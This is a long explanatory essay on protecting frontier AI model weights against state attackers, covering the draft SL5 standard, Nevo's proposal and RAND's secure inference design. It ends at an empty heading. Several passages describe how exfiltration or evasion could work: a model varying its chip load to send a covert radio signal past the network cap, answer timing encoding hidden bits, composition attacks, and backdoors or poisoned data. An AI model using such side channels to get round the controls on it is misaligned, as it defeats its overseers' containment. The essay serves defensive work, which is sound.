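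Inspectors assumed some of the devices were already working, so they searched in silence. They worked around the clock, often in the cold and dark because the building had no reliable heat or power, and found devices throughout the structure. In 1987, an investigation led by James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary and CIA director, concluded that the United States did "not yet understand either the technology or the underlying strategy". Engineers eventually worried that removing more devices would weaken the building.

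The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, reported in *Overseas Construction* (1987) that the State Department had first expected the whole complex, including housing, to cost $75 million to $100 million. GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1987) found that by March 1987, Congress had appropriated $192 million and the department had spent about $137 million. The office building accounted for only part of these sums. Changes to improve security had cost more than any other changes to the plans.

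### Which floors to replace

The Senate committee recommended demolition in 1987, and President Reagan decided on it in October 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Decides to Raze Bugged Moscow Offices*. The Bush administration reconsidered and reached the same decision in December 1989. But many in Congress objected to paying for the building twice and refused the money for 1991. *Embassy Moscow* (Hyde, 1990) set out the choices and their estimated costs.

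| Option | Estimate in 1990 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the top three floors | $202 million | Five bugged floors remain |
| Replace the top five floors | $225 million | Three bugged floors remain |
| Demolish and rebuild on the same foundation | $270 million | Cost; the foundation might contain devices |
| Finish the building for ordinary work and add a secure annex | $320 million to $350 million | Needs more land and years of negotiation |

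GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990) attributed most of the $270 million to special security requirements and said the figure was probably too low. Inflation and delays had already added about $13 million.

Hyde argued against keeping bugged floors even for unclassified work. Staff can't avoid every hint of secret business all day, he wrote, and the KGB could learn from their gossip and quarrels whom to recruit. AI researchers who work in ordinary offices around a protected enclave have the same problem.

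According to *Cleaning the Bug House* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012), the head of the KGB gave the US ambassador the plans for the bugging operation and a case of devices in December 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing. The Americans could not be sure that the plans were complete, so they still couldn't use the building for secret work. A new agreement with Russia in June 1992 was more useful because it allowed Americans to build with American materials.

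The final plan, known as Top Hat, was close to the cheapest option in the table. U.S. Embassy Moscow's *About the Embassy* gives the dates. Congress appropriated $240 million for fiscal years 1992 and 1993 and approved the plan in October 1994. American firms with Top Secret clearance designed and built it. From January 1997 they took the eight-storey building down to the sixth-floor slab, then added four new floors and a penthouse for secret work. The fifth floor became a transition to the controlled area above. The embassy could move in on May 5, 2000, almost 15 years after the Americans had locked out the Soviet workers. The building work took less than three and a half of those years. Most of the delay came from disputes over what to do and negotiations with Moscow.

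Nobody could promise that the result was free of devices. Hyde had said in 1990 that such a promise would be impossible even with a complete rebuild. The aim was to make new devices hard to plant and likely to be found.

### Giving up on the old parts

The people who fixed the helicopter and the embassy built something new that they had reason to trust and kept the old parts away from anything that mattered, rather than trying to clean everything. The helicopter's engineers assumed that the camera software was full of vulnerabilities, and Top Hat's designers moved secret work out of the embassy's lower floors. The repairs to Multics, by contrast, left its users dependent on tens of thousands of lines of code that nobody could fully check.

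This approach depends on keeping the trusted part small. Mathematicians and engineers could prove properties of 10,000 lines of kernel code, and cleared workers could watch every delivery for a few floors. The boundary around the trusted part must also have few crossings, such as the narrow message channels on the helicopter or the transition floor in Moscow. Finally, someone has to control where the materials come from. US officials learned this at great expense with the embassy, while the helicopter engineers largely assumed it was taken care of.

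An AI developer can apply this to an existing site, but it has to replace more of the old equipment than it might like. The embassy could move its secrets upstairs, away from the compromised concrete, but a developer can't move weights away from the accelerators that use them. The servers, accelerators and network of a weight enclave therefore all have to be inside the trusted boundary. If the developer can't establish where its current machines have been and who has had access to them, it needs new ones.

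Moving to a new campus doesn't remove this problem. The Moscow embassy was compromised while it was still under construction, and the United States had to spend another 15 years in an old building with its own security problems. That case was extreme because the attacker supplied both the workers and the concrete, and a foreign state would have far less opportunity at a data center in the United States. But developers in a hurry buy power and cooling equipment as prefabricated modules, much as the State Department accepted precast concrete, and they seldom have their own people in the factory. If they don't check the modules until they arrive, they may have to search for implants in a finished building, as the American inspectors did in Moscow.

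## The SL5 Standard: what must be planned before construction

A developer that doesn't want to search a finished building for implants has to decide on its protections before it orders the concrete, cooling modules and chips. The draft SL5 standard attempts to list these decisions. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that has worked since March 2025 on ways for AI developers to reach RAND's highest security level. They updated the text in June 2026 but kept the version number and did not change the list of *Open Questions*.

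### Ready within six months of a decision

Six people wrote the draft, with input from a technical group of about 100 people from AI laboratories, government and data center companies. They thank OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security, former security chiefs of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. These contributors don't necessarily endorse the text, and no company has committed to building what it describes.

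The task force wants laboratories to have the option of working at SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch within six months of deciding to. It doesn't ask them to work at SL5 today. Anything that takes longer than six months to obtain must therefore exist before the decision. A laboratory can change its rules on who may open a file in a week, but it can't put up a shielded building or get a chip maker to redesign an accelerator in six months. Version 0.1 covers only items that take this long: buildings, hardware, and organisational abilities such as vetting staff.

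By contrast, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organised crime and insiders, and RAND designed them so that a company could introduce them within six to 12 months. A laboratory can therefore wait until it sees the need before starting on SL3, but it will be years late if it does the same with SL5.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft, version 0.1, as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a standard US catalogue of security controls, so it mainly contains the requirements that SL5 adds to that catalogue. The complete version will also build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information. A developer that met every requirement in version 0.1 would still have to do most of the ordinary security work.

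The target date may be too late. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the current path, AI research will likely be automated before anyone reaches SL5. This warning concerns the laboratories that the draft is mainly meant for. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, made the general point that secure sites and supply chains take years, while models improve within months.

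Some of the preparation is cheap, though. The blog post *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* proposes laying extra network cables without using them yet. It also proposes recording which internet addresses employees use, with their consent, so the lab learns early what an air gap would break.

### A network inside a network

The draft design has two layers. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to the internet or any other outside system. The developer does its research, trains its models and uses them internally on this network. The network can link several sites, including an office in San Francisco, which partly answers Thiergart's worry that leading engineers won't move to the desert. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

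Weight enclaves form the inner layer. They hold the "covered models", which the developer itself has decided need SL5 protection. Any work that needs direct access to those weights, including training, fine-tuning, inference, and interpretability research, must run inside an enclave. Each enclave stays within one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly.

Hardware enforces an egress limit on each enclave, and anything too large for it leaves on encrypted drives that people carry. Thiergart and colleagues treat this limit as the defense that still holds when all others have failed and nobody has noticed the attack. It works only if the weights are much larger than the output researchers need. If that stops being true, the developer needs other controls. The draft lets each developer set the limit.

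The cap does little to protect training code and other insights, which are far smaller, so they depend on the air gap around the outer network.

### The building around it

All equipment on the SL5 Network, including researchers' terminals, must be in what the draft calls a Red Zone. The construction rules come from ICD 705, the directive for SCIFs, which are rooms where US officials handle intelligence material. The walls, floor and ceiling must form one continuous, soundproofed barrier, with no gaps where ducts, pipes and power lines pass through. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, and then they can't open. People enter through mantraps, small vestibules in which the second door stays locked until the system has checked the person inside.

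Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if secret material is locked in approved containers, and within five if it is out in the open. Running servers can't be locked in such containers, so a data hall would presumably need the five-minute response. A remote campus needs its own guards because it can't count on police from the nearest town to arrive that quickly.

The electronic requirements are stricter still. TEMPEST rules require shielding against radio signals and filtered power, because an eavesdropper can learn something about a computation from the electricity it draws. Staff must remove or disable all wireless equipment, and the standard bans cameras, microphones and video calls. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of the Red Zone need hardened, alarmed conduits even if the traffic is encrypted, whereas ordinary SCIF rules require them only for unencrypted traffic.

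Machines that process covered models also need shielded racks inside the shielded building. The specification is 100 decibels of attenuation between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz. Attenuation in decibels is

*A* = 10 log₁₀(*P*ᵢₙ / *P*ₒᵤₜ),

where *P*ᵢₙ is the signal's power without the shield and *P*ₒᵤₜ its power with it. At 100 decibels, one ten-billionth of the power gets through. In open space a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so the shield has the same effect as moving the eavesdropper 100,000 times farther away. Someone 10 metres from the rack would receive as little as someone 1,000 kilometres from an unshielded one. A badly fitted door or an untreated coolant pipe can undo much of this, which is a good reason to design the shield and the plumbing together.

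The racks also protect against the AI itself. Thiergart and colleagues point out that an advanced model might vary the load on its own chips to send a radio signal, which would bypass the cap on the network connection.

Commercial data centers don't normally have any of this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that current data center standards rarely recommend enough control of emitted signals, except at classified sites. ICD 705 was not written for AI data halls, and Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 may need an updated version. The task force has since drafted an overlay called AI705, which covers secure work areas and emissions from AI data centers. A task force member was scheduled to present it at a July workshop held by the US standards agency, NIST (2026).

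### Who may go in

Under the draft, every job has one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary staff at level one to custodians of the weights at level five. All employees complete a private version of the US security clearance application form. From level three up, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Employees at levels four and five are also interviewed, as are their references. The company rechecks custodians every 13 months, and they accept restrictions that continue after they leave.

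Any sensitive operation on the weights needs approval from two people, one of whom must be a custodian. The draft suggests enforcing this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone, even with full control of a computer.

The rule for entering a Red Zone looks harder to follow. Only custodians may enter unescorted, at least two authorised people must be present at all times, and a custodian must continuously escort everyone else. This suits a data hall that a few technicians visit, but researchers' terminals are in Red Zones too. Read literally, the rule requires every researcher to become a custodian or work all day under escort. If one custodian could watch ten people, an office of 500 researchers would need 50 escorts on duty. Making all 500 researchers custodians would defeat the purpose of keeping that group small and closely checked. The standard will probably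 need a separate rule for offices.

### One experiment, from question to result

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco has an idea for a training method that might make the company's best model better at mathematics. She leaves her phone outside and sits down at a wired terminal in a Red Zone. Her experiment could then go as follows:

1. She sends her question to the covered model, which runs in a weight enclave at a data center in another state.
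2. The model works through several designs and writes a plan. Software inside the enclave throws away the reasoning and sends out only the plan. If the reasoning runs to 20,000 words and the plan to 500, this saves about 98 percent of the outgoing data.
3. A less capable model on the outer network turns the plan into code and trains some small test models with it. The code runs in a confined machine with few privileges, so it doesn't have to pass a full human review first.
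4. The experiment needs a collection of problems from the internet. These go into a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools check them for material designed to poison or hijack a model, and people look at whatever the tools flag.
5. The small models improve, so she wants to try the method on the covered model. Her code now has to pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it enters the enclave, where the accelerators refuse to run anything unsigned.
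6. The new weights stay in the enclave. She gets test scores and perhaps a graph of the training run through the capped connection.

Steps 2 to 4 could be nearly as quick as they are today, apart from the lack of internet access. This speed matters because much research on new methods uses small models first. The delay comes in step 5 and most affects people who study the covered model directly. An interpretability researcher may try 30 small changes in a notebook in one day. Notebooks and other interactive coding tools are forbidden inside the enclave, and if testing and signing took two hours per change, she could try about four a day.

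A developer could soften this by approving a fixed set of measuring tools in advance and letting researchers combine them freely, but a thief could combine them too. For example, a tool that returns one layer's inputs and outputs reveals the layer's weights if someone uses it often enough. Thiergart and colleagues use the term "composition attack" for a sequence of permitted operations that together leak the secret. They require accelerators in an enclave to guard against such attacks, but no current product does.

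### Chips that don't trust their own server

A server's main processor, called the host, sends data and programs to the accelerator and collects the results. If the host can read the accelerator's memory, an attacker who takes over the host can read the weights there. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want accelerators that would keep the weights safe even on a compromised server.

Data would reach such a chip in encrypted form. The chip would first cut off the host's access to part of its memory, then decrypt the data there and do the computation. It would encrypt the result before letting the host back in. To do this, it needs several features that the maker has to put into the silicon:

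- An identity key, fixed at the factory, and protected storage for other keys.
- Memory isolation that the accelerator controls and the host can't override.
- Attestation, so that other machines can check it before they send it anything.
- Encryption on the links between accelerators, which constantly exchange data during training.
- Signature checks on all code, including the small programs that carry out single mathematical operations.
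- Protection against tampering around the computing cores and memory, where the weights have to be unencrypted.

The accelerators on sale when Thiergart and colleagues wrote fell short of this list. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, for example, relies on a protected area in the host's processor to isolate its memory and verify its code, so an attacker who breaks into that area also gets past the accelerator's defenses. Chip vendors also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. A bank that rents cloud servers can accept this because it mainly worries about hackers and other customers, but an SL5 site has to expect that a state will bribe a technician to attach a probe.

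Confidential inference means running a model so that outsiders can see neither the weights nor the users' data. Anthropic, in a paper on the subject, lists two approaches: support built into the accelerator, or a bridge from a protected area in the host's processor. The bridge doesn't require a new generation of accelerators, but the developer still has to trust the host's processor, so it wouldn't meet the draft's requirement.

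Thiergart and colleagues mention two ways to stop composition attacks. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design named after Huawei's Ascend accelerators. In this design, the accelerator controls its own memory and its firmware checks that operations run in an approved order, so the host can't assemble a harmful sequence. The other is to merge many small operations into a few large programs, known as fused kernels, and verify that these can't leak data either alone or together. A laboratory could do this without a chip maker's help, but the software would be more complicated, and every change to the model might require verifying the programs again.

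The gap was probably still open in mid-2026. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what AI security needed most. Confidential computing for weights, code and data came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. The programme of NIST's July workshop included talks on confidential computing from Qualcomm and HPE, so hardware companies are working on it. None of this evidence comes from testing a particular 2026 chip, and newer accelerators may have closed part of the gap. But in June the task force still listed it as an open question whether suitable accelerators would be available in time.

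Buyers can't influence these features once the maker has settled a chip's architecture, so a developer can't pay for changes at the last minute. If a chip takes three years from that stage to delivery, a laboratory that wants these features in a 2029 data center has to request them by 2026.

Buyers should also test a sample of the accelerators before accepting a delivery, to see whether the isolation, attestation and signature checks work. Sampling works well for finding a fault that all the chips share, but it can easily miss a few altered ones. If a spy had altered one accelerator in 1,000, a sample of 100 would have about a 90 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of including none of the altered ones. The draft therefore adds physical inspection of critical parts, including X-rays, and checks on suppliers and their subcontractors.

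### What the authors haven't settled

Thiergart and colleagues publish their doubts along with their requirements, and some of the doubts concern the basic design.

The SL5 Standard leaves open whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Separate racks would be the easiest to fit into an existing hall, but a large training run spreads over many racks, and every cable and coolant pipe between them has to pass through shielding. Technicians who look after other equipment would also be working right next to the enclave. A separate room needs only one outer shield, but it may share power, cooling and fire suppression with its neighbours, and the standard doesn't settle how far to separate those systems. A separate building avoids most of these problems at the highest price. The standard also leaves open whether racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding. The answers will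 largely determine how much of an existing data center its owner would have to rebuild.

Private vetting may not be good enough. The draft describes its checks as the strongest that a company can carry out by itself, but a company can't search intelligence files, and laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor its staff. Government clearances would be the obvious remedy, but Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that the US clearance process was too slow for the industry and that many technical staff, some perhaps in critical positions, were not US citizens. She wanted new checks that foreign employees could pass. A year later, the task force still had no equivalent screening standard for them. Requiring two people for each operation helps, because a foreign intelligence service would have to recruit both, but either could still reveal what they know.

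The draft standard might rule out training across several sites. Developers increasingly want to combine data centers because no single place has enough electricity, but the sites then have to exchange model updates over fast connections, which the draft forbids between enclaves. A courier could easily carry enough data, since 100 terabytes of drives a day amounts to about nine gigabits per second, but the sites would have to wait for each delivery. A run that takes one training step every ten seconds completes 8,640 steps in a day, and two copies of a model that train separately for that long may drift too far apart to merge well. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange drives once a day.

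They would reconsider the ban if someone showed that encryption devices could protect a long-distance connection against a state. Even then, a fast link would let data leave the enclave without a bandwidth cap, and a thief might redirect it. Until somebody solves this, a developer that wants SL5 is probably safest building one very large site, which needs a very large power supply.

Nobody can reliably detect poisoned data either. The draft requires screening of all incoming data, but acknowledges that the best current methods don't work against sophisticated attackers. If a laboratory imported ten billion documents and its tools flagged one in 1,000, people would have ten million to review. At a minute each, that would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work. The draft allows reviewers to check only a sample, which tells them how well the tools work but lets individual poisoned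 documents through. An air gap is therefore more reliable at preventing theft of the weights than at keeping out bad data.

The last gap is self-certification. A government official accredits an ordinary SCIF, but under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager would decide whether a site complies. Anthropic narrowed its own security standard eight days before releasing a model under it, which shows the risk. The task force itself asks whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

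### Can companies afford it?

Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate what a compliant site would cost. They say that government may have to help where private methods fall short, such as in vetting. It could also give companies access to the NSA's best encryption devices and to trusted chip factories, which they can normally use only for government work. Gekker and colleagues go further, writing that state threats exceed what any single company can address and calling for public money for measures that a company couldn't justify commercially.

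This confirmation is weaker than it seems because the two groups overlap. Thiergart and colleagues thank three of the agenda's authors, including Gekker. Several of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI laboratories and could profit from stricter standards. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. Still, people with no stake in the project have so far published little about whether the draft is practical or worth its price.

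In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a talk about protecting an AI data center from a state, Comer and Young (2026) start with the losses that the owner can't accept, rather than with threats and technical controls. They use those losses to guide basic design choices, such as how many people need to be on site, what materials go in and out, and how connected the system must be. The draft SL5 standard does make some basic choices first, notably the air gap and the enclaves, but most of it is a list of controls. Its rule on escorts may show how a control that works in one kind of room can cause trouble in another.

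The commercial cost could be larger than the construction cost. The public can't reach any part of the SL5 Network, so a developer couldn't sell access to a covered model from inside it. Thiergart asked in her talk whether developers could continue serving models at all at SL5. A laboratory that earns its money from its best model would have to keep a less protected copy online, or keep the model to itself and earn money from what it produces internally, which few companies could afford to do today.

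### Nevo's national sprint

Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, thinks the US government should pay for much of this. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he proposes a two-to-three-year programme under the White House. He gives two reasons why the market won't provide enough security. The first is that companies bear only part of the harm from weak security. For example, if a foreign state hides a back door in a model for use in wartime, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime. The second is that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't.

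| Area | Main proposals | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit AI companies' code, rewrite insecure parts, extend formal verification to AI systems | NSA, DARPA and others |
| Hardware | Share government anti-tamper technology, fund more secure chips, trace the supply chain, perhaps stockpile critical parts | DARPA, the National Science Foundation, the Commerce Department |
| Staff | Create a screening process for AI workers, if necessary with changes to employment law | Two federal security agencies |
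| Buildings | Feasibility study, small pilots, then full-scale sites | Defense and Energy Departments |
| Operations | Mock attacks every quarter, better warnings about foreign threats | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA |

Like the task force, Nevo wants the country to have the option of SL5 without having to use it immediately, and he argues that preparing the tools doesn't slow AI development. That is true of research on chips and verification, but less obviously true of the buildings, which would compete with commercial data centers for power, accelerators and skilled builders.

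The mock attacks would fill a gap in the draft standard. The commercial testers a company can hire don't have a state's stock of undisclosed software flaws or its experience of breaking into buildings. In Nevo's plan, the agencies would use such methods and start some tests with an employee's login, to see what a traitor could do. Their results would be better evidence of security than a certificate from the company's own security officer.

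Nevo wants to begin with a study of what an SL5 data center would require and whether existing government and commercial sites could be converted. The full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them the way the Energy Department's national laboratories are run.

Before that, he would build small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones. They could serve government users and take in a model on short notice if its developer discovered only after training that it was too dangerous to leave where it was. Such a pilot avoids several problems that Thiergart and colleagues haven't solved, because it doesn't need to exchange updates with other sites, its software can stay unchanged for long periods, and researchers don't have to work there every day.

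## RAND's design for a secure inference data center

In August 2026, RAND published a design for a secure inference data center, a site designed to meet SL5 that, like Nevo's pilots, only runs finished models. During inference, accelerators use a trained model's weights to compute an answer to someone's question, without changing the weights. The SL5 Standard's isolated network, by contrast, has to accommodate researchers who train and alter models all day.

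The design splits the system into strictly separated realms, with formally verified protocols for passing data between them, and also relies on data diodes. These measures should protect the weights, the algorithms, and users' questions and answers. RAND calls the method "concept-to-circuit", meaning that engineers derive each part, down to the electronics, from the purpose of the whole site.

### Starting from what must not happen

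In a March 2026 talk, Comer, who works at RAND, and Young, a consultant, explained the reasoning that leads to such a site. They didn't mention RAND's design by name, but their decisions closely match the constraints RAND listed five months later.

RAND used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT developed to prevent accidents in complex systems such as aircraft. The analyst first lists the losses that the owner can't accept, such as a foreign state getting a usable copy of the weights, and then identifies the conditions under which each loss could happen. Finally, the analyst works out what every person or machine that controls the system must do, or must never do, to prevent those conditions.

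Comer and Young listed the steps that a generic data center carries out, removed every step and feature they could, and constrained what remained. They then refined the result and repeated the process. For example, an ordinary inference service lets administrators log in remotely, downloads updates, and saves the contents of memory when a program crashes, but it doesn't need any of these features to accept requests and return answers.

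RAND's SL3 report instead lists controls against 31 routes of attack. A company that follows such a list keeps remote login and adds strong authentication, logging and perhaps a second person's approval. Each of these controls can fail, and none is needed if the company removes remote login.

Comer and Young arrived at five basic decisions. The last column of the table gives the likely benefit of each.

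| Topic | Decision | Likely benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Tolerate delays and interruptions | No emergency bypass to keep the service running |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | No update servers or remote administration to attack |
| Design | Custom and special-purpose | No features that only other customers need |
| Materials | Restricted physical inputs | Fewer deliveries that could contain an implant |
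| People | Minimal staff on site | Fewer employees for a spy to recruit |

Comer and Young also concluded that the usual approach, a general-purpose system with controls added, "has limited upside". If they are right, most retrofits can improve security only to a limited extent. But their evidence is a single design exercise, and nobody has tested the resulting design by attacking it. The method also depends heavily on who uses it. They needed experts in each subject, and a facilitator wherever they departed from the standard procedure. If the group overlooks a loss, nothing in the design addresses it, whereas a long list of controls might cover it by chance. Auditors can also check a list more easily than a chain of reasoning.

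### How a data diode works

A data diode typically consists of an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. The receiving side has no light source, so no software flaw or stolen password can make it send anything back. A firewall restricts traffic with software and rules, which an attacker can change deliberately or an administrator can change by mistake.

The idea of a data diode dates back to at least 1988. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) cites a paper from that year on using digital diodes to design provably correct networks. It also cites a commercial diode, an open-source one, and work on cybersecurity at nuclear fuel facilities and on moving data between classified and unclassified networks.

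Most internet software doesn't work across a diode because the sender waits for the receiver to confirm each piece of data. The sender on a diode never gets a confirmation, so it has to send extra copies. If the link loses one packet in 1,000, independently of the others, and the sender transmits every packet three times, the link loses all three copies of about one packet in a billion.

The direction of the diode determines what it protects. An inward diode keeps secrets in, but malicious data can still enter. Secrets can leave through an outward diode, but attackers can't send commands back through it, which is why a power plant might use one to publish its sensor readings.

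An inference site has to receive questions and send out answers, which conflicts with a security model from the 1970s. In that model, developed by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, information may flow from less secret to more secret places but never back. Questions could therefore enter the site, but answers could not leave, because the machine that writes them has read the weights. The site has to make an exception for answers, and its protection against theft largely depends on how narrow that exception is.

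Two diodes pointing in opposite directions separate incoming from outgoing traffic. Each direction can then have its own simple checks, and someone who breaks into the computer that receives questions can't send data out over the same cable. The diodes don't isolate the model, though, because an attacker who can send questions and read the answers still has two-way communication with it.

Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, avoid the exception by running the model on the user's terminal, which receives data through a diode or a broadcast signal and has no path back to any outside network. They support the design with a formal argument about a defined attacker, and have filed a provisional patent application for it. For a frontier model, however, every terminal would contain a copy of the weights that its owner has to guard, and a model of several terabytes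 would need a terminal the size of a server rack.

### One question, from the terminal to the answer

The layout below illustrates one of several ways that partitions, diodes and verified protocols could fit together. It is not RAND's own plan. An intake partition checks questions, a model partition holds the weights, and a release partition sends out answers.

Suppose 40 hospitals report an illness that nobody recognises. A doctor at a national health agency wants to consult an AI model about it. The government keeps the model at a secure site because it could also help someone design a pathogen.

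1. The doctor writes her question at a terminal outside the site and attaches the hospital reports. The terminal converts everything to plain text and signs it with her key.
2. The intake computer checks the signature, the length and the characters. It rejects PDFs, images and anything else that needs a complicated program to read, because attackers often hide malicious code in such files.
3. Intake sends the text through a diode to the model partition. Through a second diode, it tells the release partition only that question 4,127 is due one answer.
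4. The accelerators compute the answer. The model can't search the web or run programs outside its partition, and the software is the same as on the day the site opened.
5. The answer goes through a third diode to the release partition, which checks that question 4,127 is still open and that the text is no longer than 8,000 bytes, or about 2,000 tokens. It pads shorter answers to the same length.
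6. Release sends the answer at the next fixed time, perhaps on the minute, and closes the question. The model partition erases the conversation.

If the doctor has a follow-up question, her terminal has to send the whole conversation again. This is inconvenient, but it prevents the next user from extracting anything from her conversation.

Commercial services already separate some of this work. In its design for confidential inference, Anthropic uses one server to process and tokenize the customer's text, and another to run the model on accelerators. Both need to read the customer's text, but only the second needs the weights. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers, but Anthropic's paper on the subject describes it as too immature for AI inference at the necessary scale and speed. The weights therefore have to be readable somewhere during the calculation, and an SL5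 site has to protect that place physically.

### What a proof could guarantee

In this layout, the release partition needs to enforce only a few rules, and engineers could prove that its code always follows them. The most important is that each question gets at most one answer. If intake has accepted *q* questions and an answer can't exceed *L* bytes, the total that has left the site is at most

*D* = *q* × *L*.

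This holds even if an attacker controls the whole model partition, because that partition can't create new questions. With 10,000 questions a day and 8,000 bytes per answer, at most 80 megabytes can leave each day, or about 7.4 kilobits per second. Stealing a terabyte of weights would take 34 years, even if every answer consisted entirely of stolen data and no user noticed.

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies the same principle to existing buildings. MIRI argues that defenses become much cheaper if the defender tolerates a slow leak of information instead of trying to stop every bit.

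Fixed release times close a smaller leak. Suppose an attacker inside the model partition could choose when each answer left, to the nearest millisecond within a ten-second window. With 10,000 possible times, the timing of each answer could carry log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13 hidden bits. Twenty answers would be enough to send out a 256-bit encryption key. Sending every answer on the minute removes this channel, but is practical only if users can wait.

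A proof about the protocol doesn't cover the meaning of an answer. The release computer can count bytes, but it can't detect whether an odd choice of words encodes part of a secret. RAND also wants its design to protect algorithms, but the cap, like any egress limit, does little for them because a description of the model's architecture would fit into one answer. The site therefore has to prevent malicious code from running next to the weights, which is much easier if nobody ever installs new code there.

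### Why every part should do little

Leading laboratories can have up to billions of lines of code, according to IFP, the think tank that published Nevo's proposal. Nobody can prove much about a system of that size. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs and 1,000 form 499,500, and any pair might behave in a way the designers didn't expect. RAND therefore wants a minimal set of purpose-built features, and reserves formal methods for the components that need the highest assurance.

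The release computer in the illustration might need a few thousand lines of code. Proofs for the larger kernel in the HACMS helicopter took specialists years, and RAND is paying for a test of whether AI can speed up such proofs. The software firm Galois describes the project in *High Voltage*. It and a partner, Math, Inc., will try to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, a widely used program for encrypted connections. Those lines handle the handshake, in which two computers agree on keys, so they resemble the code a secure site needs between its partitions. Galois writes that the method has not yet been shown to work at scale.

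Accelerators are the hardest part to simplify. Companies sell the same chips for training, scientific computing and graphics, so the chips include commands to copy and rearrange memory in almost any way. Gekker and colleagues propose a chip that performs only the operations a transformer, the standard type of language model, needs to answer questions. It would have no general-purpose commands for an attacker to misuse, and it would control the timing of access to shared connections so that programs couldn't use timing to leak data. The chip was still a proposal in July 2026. Until someone builds it, a secure site has to treat its accelerators as large, unverified components and rely on the partitions around them.

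### The price

RAND names limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access as constraints that make its design unsuitable for general use.

Limited connectivity makes current AI systems much less useful. A model that can't search the web has no information about the day's events unless the user includes it in the question. It also can't work through a company's files by itself, and an answer of thousands of pages would exceed the cap.

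Because the software is fixed, known bugs may stay in place for months. Security experts normally recommend installing updates promptly, but an update also brings in new code from outside, and an attacker who corrupts it gets past all the facility's barriers. Whether it's safer to patch or to wait depends on whether anyone can reach the bug, and few attackers could reach one behind an intake that accepts only plain text.

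Restricted physical access makes repairs slow. If a site has 1,000 accelerators, 5 percent of them fail each year, and technicians enter once a quarter, about 12 would be broken by the time of each visit. Large models run on groups of accelerators, so if one failure stops a group of eight, nearly 100 could be idle, or almost a tenth of the site. Software that moves work around broken chips would recover most of that capacity, but it would also add the kind of feature that the designers are trying to remove.

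RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An intelligence agency has relatively few users, already vets them, and is used to working on isolated networks. Its questions can also be valuable enough to justify the cost. The design suits emergency response less well because Comer and Young chose to tolerate delays and interruptions. A doctor investigating an outbreak over several days can wait a minute or even an hour for an answer, but a team that has to respond to a cyber attack within seconds would need a site with more spare capacity or a less protected model.

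### Why a laboratory can't do its research there

RAND's design keeps the software and weights fixed, but staff at a research laboratory write new training code every day and produce new weights with every run. If engineers needed a month to verify each change to the software that runs alongside the weights, they could make 12 changes a year.

New weights are less of a problem than new code. If a new model keeps the old architecture, the site can load it without changing the software that runs it, so a courier could deliver an improved version every few months. A new architecture may need new software and new proofs. A chip with only a few built-in operations might not run it at all, so such a chip would be least suitable for researchers looking for better architectures.

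Automated research also produces far more output. If Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents each wrote 50 tokens per second, they would produce about 48 megabits per second, some 6,500 times as much as the illustrative site releases. Even if 98 percent of that text was reasoning that could stay inside, the remaining 2 percent would exceed the site's limit about 130 times over. If the site released that 2 percent, a terabyte disguised as research output could leave in a little over three months instead of 34 years.

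Research insights are even harder to contain because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress, nobody can isolate them as a single digital artifact. An inference site holds one model and the software to run it. It doesn't need the training code, the records of failed experiments or the people who remember them, so a spy inside would find much less to steal.

That makes an inference site easier to protect, but it leaves the laboratory that trained the model as exposed as before. If a foreign state copied the weights from the training cluster before the courier left, the secure site would be protecting weights the state already had. If the state planted a back door during training, the model would still contain it at the secure site. A developer can use RAND's design to protect a model after training, but still needs a well-protected place to train it.

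### What exists today

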